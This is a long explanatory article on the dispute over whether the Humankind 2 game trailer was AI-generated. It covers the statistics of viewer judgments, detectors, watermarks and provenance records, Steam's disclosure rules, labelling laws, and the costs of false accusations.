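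Amplitude's reply that actors had performed on real sets addressed the claim that the trailer was made with AI. Even if the reply was entirely true, the trailer could still look bad, so Amplitude had not answered people who typed "AI slop" mainly to mean "this looks horrible."

Creative Bloq moved in the opposite direction. It agreed that the footage had the uncanny quality of AI video but, citing the actors, sets and props, called the result more interesting and creative than prompting and said people should celebrate it. Amplitude's statement had not changed the footage. There is a reasonable defence of this reaction, since people often admire things partly for the skill and labour behind them, as they do with a hand-carved chair. Learning about the labour can change how much they admire the film, though a stretched face will still look unnatural.

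The directors also linked how a film looks to how it was made. They told Muse by Clios that they chose live action because the film needed to feel organic. Many viewers found it artificial, so filming real people evidently doesn't guarantee an organic feel.

The meaning of "AI" shifted too. Accusers used it both for a wholly generated film and for a few generated parts, and some may have been reacting only to CGI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the term has no single clear referent, so the target of a criticism can change without anyone acknowledging it. They were writing about street protests and regulation, but the trailer dispute is a small example of the same problem.

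### What one viewer's verdict is worth

How much a verdict of "AI" should count depends on the viewer's hit rate and false-positive rate, and also on the base rate, the share of all trailers under judgment that really are generated. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(generated, given a verdict of "AI") = b·H / [b·H + (1 − b)·F]

Here b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-positive rate. In the test by Liang and colleagues, H was 60.3% and F was 22.8%.

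Suppose a viewer with those rates watches 1,000 trailers, of which 100 are generated. The viewer says "AI" to about 60 of the generated trailers and about 205 of the other 900, so about 23% of the 265 accusations are right. Most are wrong because the other trailers outnumber the generated ones nine to one, not because the viewer is especially suspicious. If 500 of the 1,000 are generated, the same viewer makes about 302 correct accusations and 114 false ones, so about 73% are right.

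| Share of trailers that are generated | Verdicts of "AI" that are right | Generated trailers among those not called "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 23% | 5% |
| 25% | 47% | 15% |
| 50% | 73% | 34% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |

An accusation that a work is AI-generated becomes more likely right than wrong when the share of works that are AI-generated passes about 27%. Nobody knows the true share for game trailers, and it depends on which works one counts. Someone scrolling through first-person clips of plague towns on TikTok is probably watching mostly generated video, so a verdict of "AI" will usually be right. The same person, with the same ability to spot AI, can be wrong much more often at a showcase of expensive trailers, where fewer are wholly generated.

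These rates are also the most favorable to viewers, because Liang and colleagues' test found the highest ratio of hits to false positives of the six tests of real and generated video. With the rates that Xue and colleagues found among American adults, an accusation would be right 16% of the time at a base rate of 10%, and 63% at a base rate of 50%.

The calculation looks worse for the narrower accusation that a generator supplied only part of the picture. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers said "AI" for 32% of historical clips with generated surroundings and about 28% of real film and historical clips. At those rates, a verdict of "AI" raises the probability from 10% to only 11%. The rates come from very few clips, so the exact result means little, but a viewer's impression may be almost worthless for this question. However, the base rate for trailers with *some* generated material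 must be at least as high as for wholly generated ones, and is probably much higher.

Gizmodo said that consumers are "justifiably primed" to expect AI. Bayes' rule supports this up to a point, because a suspicion is more likely to be right as generated trailers become more common. But primed viewers may also accept weaker evidence. Suppose Liang and colleagues' reviewers became suspicious enough to label 40% of real videos as AI-generated, without getting better at telling real videos from generated ones. Under the signal detection model, the share of generated videos they caught would rise to about 77%. But if 10% of videos were generated, their accusations would be right only 18% of the time, down from 23%.

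### Why a loud chorus proves little

Gizmodo described an "immediate online chorus" against the trailer. Such a chorus is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filmed trailer could draw one too. If 10,000 people watch a filmed trailer and 22.8% of them take it for AI, that is about 2,300 people. If one in twenty of them posts about it, more than 100 accusations will appear.

A generated trailer with the same audience would convince about 6,000 people and produce about 300 posts. Someone who finds 300 posts can't tell whether 10,000 people watched a generated trailer or 26,000 watched a filmed one. The number of accusations means little without the number of viewers who saw nothing wrong, and those viewers have little reason to post.

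A proper count of the viewers who say "AI" and those who don't could be very informative. If viewers judge independently, each verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds of AI generation by H/F, or about 2.6, and each viewer who doesn't say "AI" multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F), or about 0.51. Suppose the base rate is 10%. If six viewers out of ten say "AI", the odds rise 24-fold and the probability reaches 73%. If only two out of ten say it, the probability falls to 0.4%, so that result is evidence that the trailer was filmed. The votes favour AI only when more than about 41% of viewers say "AI".

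Larger groups would do better. Among 100 independent viewers, about 60 would call a generated trailer AI and about 23 would say the same of a filmed one. Random variation would rarely close a gap that wide, so a majority vote would almost always be right. This is an example of the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which requires voters to be right more often than wrong and to make their mistakes independently.

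Real viewers' mistakes aren't independent, as Liang and colleagues' data show. Three reviewers judged each of 16,038 generated videos. If their mistakes on each generator's videos had been independent, all three would have called about 780 videos real, but they did so for 1,080. Two new reviewers then judged those 1,080. At the average error rate, both would have called about 11% of them real, but they did so for 58.6%. The new reviewers may have been unusually trusting, which would explain part of that gap, but the excess among the first three still suggests that some videos fool nearly everybody.

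The reviewers in that example accepted generated videos, whereas the people who said the whole *Humankind 2* trailer was generated rejected a filmed one. Shared cues can cause that mistake too. If 80 of 100 filmed trailers look ordinary and 20 look odd, and 10% of viewers call each ordinary one AI while 74% call each odd one AI, the average false-positive rate is 22.8%. In an audience of 10,000, 7,400 people would sincerely but wrongly call each odd-looking trailer AI, more than the 6,000 expected to call an average generated one AI.

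Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective number of independent observers:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

where n is the number of viewers and ρ is the correlation between two viewers' verdicts on the same trailer. In the invented example ρ is about 0.37, so 10,000 viewers are worth fewer than three independent ones. Adding more viewers gives an ever more precise measurement of how odd the trailer looks, but hardly any more information about how it was made.

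Many features of the *Humankind 2* trailer could have misled large numbers of viewers in the same way. Everyone saw the same close faces, staring midwives and resemblance to AI history clips. If a thousand people had all reacted to the lens, their reports would not have been a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

Viewers also read one another's comments. A viewer might believe that half of all such trailers are AI-generated and think this one looks real, but then see two earlier posts calling it AI. If the viewer treats those posts as independent verdicts, together they multiply the odds of AI by 7, while the viewer's own impression only halves them. The probability of AI is then 78%, so a reasonable person who thought the trailer looked real might still join the accusers. The next reader would count three opinions, although the third was based on the first two.

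A useful poll would show the trailer to randomly chosen people, separately, before they had read anything about it. For comparison, it would also show them other point-of-view films, shot through similar lenses and known to contain no generative AI. If 60% called the trailer AI and 60% said the same about those films, the poll wouldn't help determine whether the trailer was made with AI.

Crowds are better at finding faults in a video than at voting on whether it is AI-generated. If each viewer has a 1% chance of noticing an impossible detail, at least one viewer in a crowd of a thousand will almost certainly notice it, and the others can then pause the video and check. The accusation against *1666: Amsterdam* was persuasive because Aftermath could show its readers faults in buttons and jackets. One such fault is stronger evidence than any number of people saying that the picture feels wrong.

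### What a first impression is good for

People often recognise things they can't define, and a judgment can be right even if the person making it can't explain it. Shaib and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people with long experience of AI writing could reliably identify it from its structure and word choice, even without special training. Experienced viewers might develop a similar eye for video, but the AI specialists in Liu and colleagues' test caught no more fakes than the students did. Viewers of trailers also rarely learn whether they were right, which makes it hard for them to improve.

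Vague impressions are sometimes correct, as they were with the *Fallen* trailer. One of the top YouTube comments, quoted by Kotaku, called it a "weird amalgamation of AI and jank", which, as is common, conflated how the trailer was made with how good it was. Viewers had not needed to find specific errors, such as extra fingers. PC Gamer's headline about *1666: Amsterdam* said that players were right "to suspect" AI, which is more defensible than saying they knew.

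Viewers also had little else to go on. On the evening of the *Humankind 2* premiere, they had only the trailer and a Steam page, while Amplitude and its contractors held all the records of how the film was made. If people had to keep quiet until they had proof, studios could use AI in secret unless they left an obvious mistake. Several of the studios that admitted using AI did so only after players complained, and Amplitude released its making-of video because people had doubted the trailer. Gizmodo worried about the standard but agreed that people are right to look out for AI.

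A first impression can therefore be a good reason to investigate. Raising the probability from 10% to 23% is enough to justify pausing the video or asking the studio how it made the storm. The Gizmodo writer paused it and found a woman in sharp focus, which a wide lens could explain. But an impression alone is a poor basis for stating as fact that a studio used AI. For a viewer with Liang and colleagues' error rates to be 90% sure after one look, about 77% of comparable trailers would already have to be AI-generated.

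## What could prove that a trailer was made without generative AI?

No single piece of evidence could prove that a trailer contains no generative AI. The studio would have to account for everything in the picture, including the clouds and small repairs, because even one generated shot would show that it had used AI. The best proof would be a complete production record, from the original camera files to the effects artists' working files, that an outside expert could check. Amplitude's making-of video covers the shoot well but the effects poorly. AI detector results and the absence of watermarks or labels are much weaker evidence. Neither EU nor New York law gives makers of filmed work a way to certify that it was made without generative AI.

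### Making-of footage, credits and camera files

Amplitude's video is good evidence that a crew filmed real people on sets in Sofia. It is weaker evidence about the effects, because the studio chose what to show. Making-of footage can also be synthetic, like the shots of a film crew in Shift Up's music video.

A more convincing making-of would show each take as the camera recorded it, next to the finished shot. If an actor blinks at the same moment in both, the finished shot almost certainly began as that take. Artists added anything that differs between the two, so sceptics would know which parts still needed explaining. Those might be the sea and sky in the Viking scene, while a close-up of a midwife might have no such parts.

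Software can now fake this comparison by replacing the storm in a finished shot with a blue screen. Original camera files are harder to fake. Digital cinema cameras usually store a timecode and serial number with each take, and often the lens settings too, including focal length and aperture. Those settings could also resolve Gizmodo's puzzle about the running woman.

People can edit that data, but the picture itself contains a trace of the camera. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in exactly the same way, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every frame:

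I = I₀ + I₀·K + Θ

Here I is the brightness a pixel records, I₀ is what a perfect pixel would record, K is that pixel's own small deviation, and Θ is random noise. An examiner estimates K by averaging many frames from the same camera, which cancels out the random noise and leaves the camera's pattern of deviations. If the noise in a disputed take correlates strongly with K, that camera probably recorded it. The method works much better on camera originals than on a compressed YouTube video. It can also be fooled by simply filming a screen, because the recording carries the camera's pattern whatever the screen is showing.

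To make a storm with conventional CGI, effects artists normally simulate the water, render it in several layers and combine those in a compositing program, which saves a list of every element and operation. A video generator produces finished footage without any of these intermediate files. If Light VFX could open its project and render the same waves again, that would be strong evidence that no generator made them. An artist could still have used a generated picture as a texture or a distant background, so an examiner would also have to trace every imported image.

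Ads of the World published credits that name people who could vouch for this work. A statement from the effects supervisor would be stronger evidence than the denials so far. Confirmation from each artist would strengthen it further, because a supervisor may not know about every tool that a colleague used.

### What detectors can and can't establish

A reliable detector would make most of this unnecessary, because it needs only the finished video. A detector gives the video a score and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Developers set the threshold using test clips whose origin they know, and the error rate can change drastically when the video being checked comes from a different source than those clips.

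In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's false-alarm rate can change with the source of the video. They trained simple classifiers on five kinds of information about a video, some of it taken from published detectors. They set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 5% of the real clips from its own benchmark, a standard collection of test videos, then tried it on six public collections of real video. With all five kinds of information, classifiers flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection.

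| What the classifier used | Real clips flagged in its own benchmark | Real clips flagged in the worst other collection |
|---|---|---|
| General image content (CLIP) | 4–7% | 17% |
| WaveRep's final scores, based on fine pixel traces | 4–5% | 27% |
| Motion data stored in the compressed file | 5% | 31% |
| ReStraV, based on how the picture changes over time | 5% | 90% |
| WaveRep's internal features | 5% | 100% |

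The two highest figures come from a collection distributed at only three frames a second, a rate no trailer would use. But more ordinary processing also caused false alarms. Classifiers using WaveRep's scores raised them on about a quarter of one set of YouTube clips in an old format, MPEG-4, and on at most 6% after conversion to the common H.264 format. The classifiers were therefore reacting partly to how the files had been processed. These rates are for the researchers' own classifiers, so the released detectors may do better or worse.

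Such a shift can make a detector's positive result more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a tenth of trailers are generated and a detector catches 95% of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other trailers, 68% of the trailers it flags are generated, but that share falls to 28% if it wrongly flags 27% of them.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared 18 detectors on the 10,000 videos they had drawn on for their test of human viewers. When each detector was allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, WaveRep caught the most fakes, at 14.1%, followed by Skyra-RL at 11.4%. The other 16 caught 4% or less.

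If a trailer had a 10% chance of being AI-generated before testing, a flag from a detector with WaveRep's error rates would raise that chance to about 61%, while a pass would lower it only to about 9%. A flag might therefore give viewers a reason to investigate, but a pass would do very little to show that a studio made its trailer without generative AI.

Detectors at their default settings can also give opposite results. One of the 18, FIRE, labeled every video fake. Another, D3, flagged 44% of the real videos as fake, while WaveRep flagged 0.5% of them but missed 88% of the fakes. Someone who wanted a particular result for the *Humankind 2* trailer could probably find a detector that gave it.

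Compression erases many of the traces that detectors use. Liu and colleagues tested a detector called WaveRep on videos before and after re-encoding them to imitate reposting. Before re-encoding, WaveRep rated a random fake as more likely to be AI-generated than a random real video 93% of the time. After five rounds, that fell to about 50%, the same as chance. Testing the master file would avoid this problem, but viewers have only the copies on YouTube and Steam.

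Detectors can mistake unusual real footage for AI-generated video. In the test, D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real clips with optical faults than on ordinary real clips. The test didn't include wide-angle distortion or a camera running backwards through a market, though both could plausibly confuse a program that looks for odd changes between frames.

Heavy CGI could lead a detector to flag work made without generative AI or to miss generated material. A rendered storm lacks the traces that a lens and sensor leave in real footage, unless artists imitate them. A detector trained only on camera footage and generated video might therefore classify the storm as generated. If a generator supplied only the sky behind a filmed actor, the detector might miss it because the real footage dominated the score.

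Neither study's main results test CGI-heavy film separately, so they don't show how large these effects are. The closest evidence comes from real clips that Liu and colleagues relit with AI, which were the second-hardest kind of fake for WaveRep to detect. That supports the worry about missed edits but doesn't show how often CGI causes false alarms.

Cakiroglu and colleagues recommend setting a detector's threshold using real videos of the same kind as the one being tested. For this dispute, that could mean several hundred effects-heavy trailers from before 2020, which no generator could have made, all compressed in the same way as Amplitude's. If a detector flagged 30% of those, a flag on *Humankind 2* would be weak evidence that AI was used. But resetting the threshold can also make a detector miss more generated clips. When the researchers reset ReStraV's thresholds on new collections,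 it caught 22% of the generated clips instead of 39%.

### Signed records and watermarks

Makers can also record a film's history as they work, so that nobody has to infer it from the finished picture. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records are called Content Credentials, and they work as follows:

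1. The camera computes a hash of the recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It combines the hash with statements about the device and the time, then signs them with a secret key.
3. When someone edits the recording in compatible software, the program keeps the old record as an "ingredient", lists the changes, and signs a hash of the new file.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures with the matching public keys, and follows the ingredients back to the camera.

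The statements can include the type of source, with separate terms for camera footage and the output of a trained generative model. A complete record could therefore distinguish CGI from generative AI, which viewers usually can't do by eye.

A signature shows who made a statement and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the statement is true. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken. Someone could also film a screen, as with the sensor pattern.

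Support for the standard was still patchy going into 2026. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon had built it into some stills cameras, and Google had built it into its Pixel 10 phones. Sony had also introduced a camcorder that signs video, the PXW-Z300, but designed it for news crews. Adobe's Photoshop can record edits, and Adobe's video editor, Premiere, attaches credentials to frames that its Generative Extend tool generates.

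Platforms were further behind. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight of them, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. YouTube also labels signed recordings "captured with a camera", but only if nobody has significantly altered the sound or picture. A trailer with a digital storm and a space station wouldn't qualify, even if every actor in it had performed on a set.

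To certify the *Humankind 2* trailer this way, the crew would have needed cameras that sign their footage, and the artists would have needed compatible programs for modelling, rendering, compositing and editing. One incompatible program would have left a gap in the record. Nobody can create the record afterwards, because a signature made in September can't show what happened during a shoot in the summer.

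Amplitude could more easily have published a hash of the camera and project files before the premiere. If it later showed those files to an examiner, a matching hash would prove that nobody had created or changed them in response to the accusations, though it wouldn't prove that an artist had made every texture by hand.

An AI generator can watermark the footage it makes. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, slightly changes the pixels of each generated frame in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector recognises. A platform can delete Content Credentials, which are data attached to a file, whereas SynthID's pattern is in the picture itself and is designed to survive cropping and compression.

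Since December 2025, people have been able to upload videos of up to 90 seconds to Google's Gemini app and ask whether they contain the SynthID watermark, so the 73-second cut of the trailer could be checked. A positive result would be powerful evidence against BETC's denial. A negative result would not rule out generators that don't use SynthID, or generated material edited too heavily for the watermark to be detected. If, for example, 40% of generated trailers carried a detectable watermark and no filmed ones did, a negative result would lower the probability that AI was used from 10% to only about 6%.

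### Drawing under observation

One Chinese art community has a test that doesn't depend on software companies. Its members pay human artists for anime-style pictures and strongly object to hidden AI use. In an "AI duidu", or drawing bet, an artist accused of using AI draws a new picture on a livestream. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 women who had taken part, 11 of them as accusers and only three as accused artists. The others were intermediaries, and two had been both accuser and intermediary.

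The two sides agree on rules and often on a stake, which an intermediary holds. The stake is commonly two or three times the price of the artist's commissions. The accuser usually sets a subject similar to that of the disputed picture and may reveal it only when the stream begins. A second camera sometimes films the artist's hands and desk. Artists and experienced commissioners then compare the new drawing, and how the artist made it, with the disputed picture. They vote on whether AI was involved in the disputed picture, and the winner takes the stake.

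Participants reported 20 outcomes. Accusers had won ten bets, eight were cancelled, and two were still in progress. No accused artist had won. Some of these entries may describe the same bet. Some votes were lopsided. In one case 157 of 202 voters thought the artist had used AI, and in another 252 of 287 did.

These results don't show that the accusers were right, since nobody had independent proof of how the disputed pictures were made. One participant estimated that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves, and another thought this was because people rarely challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. The researchers found their participants through public posts about such bets in one community, and they warn that cases favouring the artist may be underrepresented.

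The test also measures whether an artist can draw something similar, not whether they used AI on the disputed work, so it is most useful against people who plainly can't draw that way. A skilled artist who used AI to save time would pass, while an honest one might fail because of nerves or because they normally take long breaks and use reference pictures. One accused artist drew for four hours after a day's work, was mocked by viewers, and considered the result mediocre. Another learned only after losing that finishing the drawing was not enough to win.

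Participants also described cheating with hired stand-ins, hidden reference images and corrupt intermediaries. Many still valued the bets as a deterrent or a filter, which falls short of proof. They had turned to livestreams partly because they thought AI could fake recordings of the drawing process, and the same worry applies to making-of videos.

For a trailer, the equivalent would be for Light VFX to build a new storm live from a description chosen by the doubters. That would show that a professional effects company can make a storm, which few people dispute, but not how it made the one in the trailer. A livestream of the original work would be better evidence, but the studio would have to expect the accusation before the work began.

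### Steam's missing notice

GamesRadar+ was inclined to believe Amplitude partly because the game's Steam page had no AI notice. Valve, which owns Steam, introduced its AI disclosure rule in January 2024 and reworded the form for developers two years later. The new form covers AI content that players encounter but not tools that only make developers more efficient, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, which was based on a published screenshot.

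Steam's AI disclosure rule appears to cover trailers. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the question developers must answer, which covers "the store page, and any Steam community assets or marketing materials". The question doesn't mention trailers, but a trailer is marketing material and normally appears on the store page. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* describes the same scope.

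The missing notice therefore implies that Amplitude told Valve it had used no such content. This is some evidence, because a false answer could get the studio in trouble with Valve, whose store will sell the game. But it is still the studio's own claim, based on what its contractors told it.

Valve says in *Content Survey*, its guide for developers, that its staff compare developers' answers with the game and its store page. Those staff would have as much trouble as anyone else recognising a generated sky. They are also busy. Dent (2026) reports in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* that Valve revised its release process in November to clear a backlog of approvals. According to the guide, developers must contact Steam's support team to change their answers once Valve has approved the store page, so the answers may be out of date if a studio adds a trailer later.

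Studios may also have a reason to answer no. *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* (Koselke, 2026) quotes Tim Sweeney as saying that the notice makes it "much, much, much harder" for a developer to succeed. Sweeney runs a competing shop, so he has an interest in criticising Steam, but the reaction to the *Tomb Raider* notice suggests that fear of the notice is reasonable.

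CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis that found AI disclosure notices on half of the games released on Steam in October 2026, up from 1.7% in January 2024. The analysis can't show how many of the other games should have had a notice. A missing notice would lower a 10% probability of AI to about 5% if half of the studios with AI in their trailers disclosed it, and to about 9% if only a tenth did.

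The form is also unclear about some effects work. Using a generative tool to erase a cable from a shot saves an artist time, which seems to count as the kind of efficiency that Valve doesn't ask about. But the patch of wall that replaces the cable is generated content that players will see. A studio that had made such repairs could still honestly answer no on the form, whereas BETC's statement that the film contains no generative AI should rule them out.

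### The labelling laws

Amplitude and BETC are both in Paris, so the EU's AI Act applies to them. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

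Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, about three weeks before the premiere. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give AI generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, so the trailer premiered during that grace period.

The trailer's makers might well have had to disclose realistic mothers and soldiers produced by a generator. It is less clear that they would have had to disclose a generated storm or spacecraft, since neither has to resemble anything that exists. The lack of a label is therefore weak evidence that the actors were real, and even weaker evidence that their surroundings were made without generative AI.

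Since 9 June 2026, New York law has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know is in an advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A synthetic performer is a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The definition covers figures made with generative AI "or a software algorithm", so a conventional CGI extra could also count.

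The New York law exempts advertisements for video games and other expressive works if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. A game trailer might therefore contain generated people without needing a label. Even without the exemption, a generated sky or sea would not need a label, because the law covers only synthetic performers.

Both laws impose duties only on people who use AI. A crew that films everything gets no official mark, and its work looks the same to the public as AI work that someone has failed to label. Makers can write "no generative AI" in the credits or a press release, as BETC did. In the EU, no authority checks such a claim beforehand, but if it were false, consumer law against misleading advertising might give customers some recourse.

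The marking duty may help indirectly, because a missing mark would be much better evidence that a trailer was made without AI if nearly all generators marked their output reliably. If 95% of generated trailers were marked, finding no mark would lower the probability that a trailer was made with AI from 10% to about 0.6%. Generators that people run on their own computers are the main obstacle, because users can often remove the code that adds the mark.

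| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Making-of video and credits | A shoot took place, and who worked on it | How artists made the effects |
| Camera and project files | What the crew filmed and how artists built the effects | Generated textures or repairs that an examiner misses |
| Detector | A reason to investigate | Almost everything, if the video passes |
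| Content Credentials | A signed history of the file | Gaps in the record and false statements |
| SynthID | Use of a generator that adds this watermark | Use of any other generator |
| Live recreation | The maker's skill | How the original was made |
| No notice on Steam | The studio declared no AI content | Whether the studio was right |
| No legal label | Very little | Unlabelled, exempt or minor AI use |

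## Who pays for a wrong accusation, and who should have to prove what?

Makers who are wrongly accused lose time, attention and sometimes income, while the accuser usually loses nothing. Small studios and individual artists suffer most because they have fewer ways to answer. Undisclosed AI use that nobody notices also harms people, mainly buyers who would have refused it and artists who compete with it. Demanding more proof from accusers protects honest makers but lets more hidden AI use through, and demanding more from makers does the reverse.

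### What makers lose

Coverage of the *Humankind 2* dispute gives no figure for lost money or lost places on Steam users' wishlists, and there are no sales to compare because the game isn't due until 2027. The argument may even have brought the game some publicity. But much of the coverage was about how the trailer was made rather than the game it was supposed to introduce. Zwiezen also says that people who worked hard on something real end up feeling awful "for no reason".

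Small developers describe similar problems and have less help dealing with them. According to Creative Bloq, the developer of *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar* decided to change the game's capsule art, the picture shown in Steam's listings, because so many people wrongly thought it was AI-generated. The developer feared that interested players would read the accusations under a video, suspect that the game used AI too, and lose interest. Others say that once somebody mentions AI, people ignore everything else. Some developers now avoid the sepia-tinted cartoon look common in ChatGPT's pictures, or ask the public in advance whether their art looks generated. These accounts come mostly from the developers' own posts, and none includes a measured loss.

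Individual artists have also changed their habits. Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026). One had seen people reply "this is AI" to artists' genuine work, and found it doubly frustrating because AI companies had already taken artists' work and now people were saying the work wasn't theirs. Another had heard from friends who drew fan art that they now used a more distinctive style, or recorded time-lapses of themselves drawing, to avoid being accused of using AI.

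Only one of the 15 interviewees made a living mainly from art, so for most artists like these, keeping such records would be extra unpaid work. Most of the interviewees disliked generative AI, and several were themselves suspicious of other people's pictures, checking them for malformed hands. Their reports of false accusations were also second-hand and more than two years old by the time of the trailer.

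Records don't always end the suspicion. Shen and colleagues studied a Chinese community where accused artists draw live to clear themselves. Some people there treated an artist's proof video as further evidence of guilt because it showed too few changes or no rough draft. Refusing to draw live also looked suspicious, although one participant pointed out that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". A sudden change of style could attract attention too, which makes experimenting risky. One artist who was harassed after an accusation went to the police, who opened a case for insult. The researchers found few ways for wrongly accused artists to recover their reputations.

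### What an AI label does to the same work

If people enjoy a work less when they believe AI made it, a false accusation can do damage even though the work hasn't changed. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where does the bias begin?*, using paintings made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They first asked more than 240 people to pick the AI picture from each pair, and kept 94 generated paintings that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-made.

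In the first experiment, 65 people saw 20 pairs of similar paintings, with one painting in each pair labelled "human-created" and the other "AI-generated". A second group saw the labels swapped. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same paintings averaged 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label. The gap of 0.42 is small to medium by the usual standards of psychology, and the researchers acknowledge that showing the labels side by side probably enlarged it. No group saw the paintings without labels, so the "human" label may have raised the scores as much as the "AI" label lowered them.

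In a second experiment, with 126 students, one group saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and the gap between labels was 0.11. The other group looked for at least five seconds and thought about the painting's intended meaning, and the gap was 0.45. The groups differed in time, distraction and instructions, so it is unclear which mattered. Being told to think about intended meaning may have reminded people of the supposed maker. But the result suggests that a viewer who replays a trailer after reading an accusation could mark it down more than someone who sees it once in passing.

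Every painting in these experiments was AI-generated, so the false label was always "human". *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) also tested the mistake that matters to Amplitude, labelling human work as AI. In that study, 556 people evaluated passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped. Overall, the labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of work labelled as human.

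Other experiments found no such penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels had no consistent effect on average ratings, though people who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more. *The Reel Deal*, a randomised experiment with 500 participants, found no discernible bias against film synopses presented as AI-generated, even when AI had supposedly chosen the director and cast too.

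Two studies tested conditions closer to those of a trailer on social media, and their results disagree. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research company MediaScience tested four ways of labelling video advertisements as AI-generated and found no decline in any measure of performance. But researchers quoted in Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* found that identical posts drew less engagement with an AI label, especially posts meant to create an emotional connection. The drop was smaller when the label said "AI-enhanced". The second result may be the better guide because a film about childbirth depends on emotion, but neither study matches the trailer closely enough to settle the question.

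A label describes how someone made a work, but an accusation of "AI slop" also means the work is bad, and people who reject a studio's denial imply that the studio is lying. None of these experiments measured the effect of the added charges. They probably understate the harm a hostile accusation does among people who believe it, and overstate the harm among those who don't.

Most viewers of the trailer had no trustworthy label and judged for themselves whether it was AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated, and then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. They may like a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may infer that a person made a picture because they like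 it. The data can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, some viewers called the *Humankind 2* trailer AI because they already disliked it.

### Why players are suspicious

Players have learned from several studios' admissions that games can contain undisclosed AI-generated material. Luke Plunkett, a co-founder of Aftermath, complained that even Steam's AI notices were unreliable, because neither *The Alters* nor *Clair Obscur* had carried one. After 11 Bit Studios explained the AI text in *The Alters*, he asked how anyone could know there wasn't more.

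Disclosing AI use may not remove this distrust. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, one group watched AI-generated videos while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The first group reported more doubt about whether these later videos were authentic, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed that the earlier ones were AI-generated. Studios that use AI openly may therefore still increase doubt about the work of studios that don't use it.

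Many people in the games industry share the players' dislike of the technology. The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveyed more than 2,300 professionals for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. It found that 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, 30% thought the impact was mixed and 7% thought it was positive. Opposition was highest in visual and technical art, at 64%. The negative share had been 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before, but GDC warns that changes to the survey make such comparisons difficult, so part of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

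About 1,600 respondents explained how they decide whether to use AI, and roughly 30% of them opposed any use. They objected mainly over the data used to train the models, energy consumption and jobs. The fear for jobs is understandable, since 28% of respondents had lost a job in the past two years. Only about 6% of those affected by recent layoffs said their company had given automation or AI as a reason, compared with 43% for restructuring. But "restructuring" could include replacing people with software, and companies may prefer the vaguer word.

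These are the views of people who make and sell games. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) examines players' views using 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. It compares games that disclosed generative AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which designers write rules for producing levels or worlds. The games that disclosed generative AI had lower recommendation rates and more negative reviews. The researchers also studied 600 reviews that mentioned AI and found that players took its use as a sign that the developers had invested little in the game.

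The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the poor reception, because the AI games were also cheaper on average and their reviewers had typically played for 148 minutes, against 370 for the others. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found words it associated with criticism of AI in 24.3% of negative reviews of games with an AI notice and 14.4% of those without one. These words included "lazy" and "soulless", which players also use about games made entirely by people.

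### Who should have to prove what?

Zwiezen, who openly hates AI-generated content, thinks people should have "hard evidence or confirmation" before they accuse anyone. Otherwise, Zwiezen argues, they hurt honest makers and make it easier for real slop to pass. The second harm is plausible because people stop listening to accusations that are often wrong, though the article gives no example. This standard's weakness is that studios hold most of the evidence. It works better if an impossible detail, such as a sixth finger, counts as evidence, and if people can question a studio without evidence.

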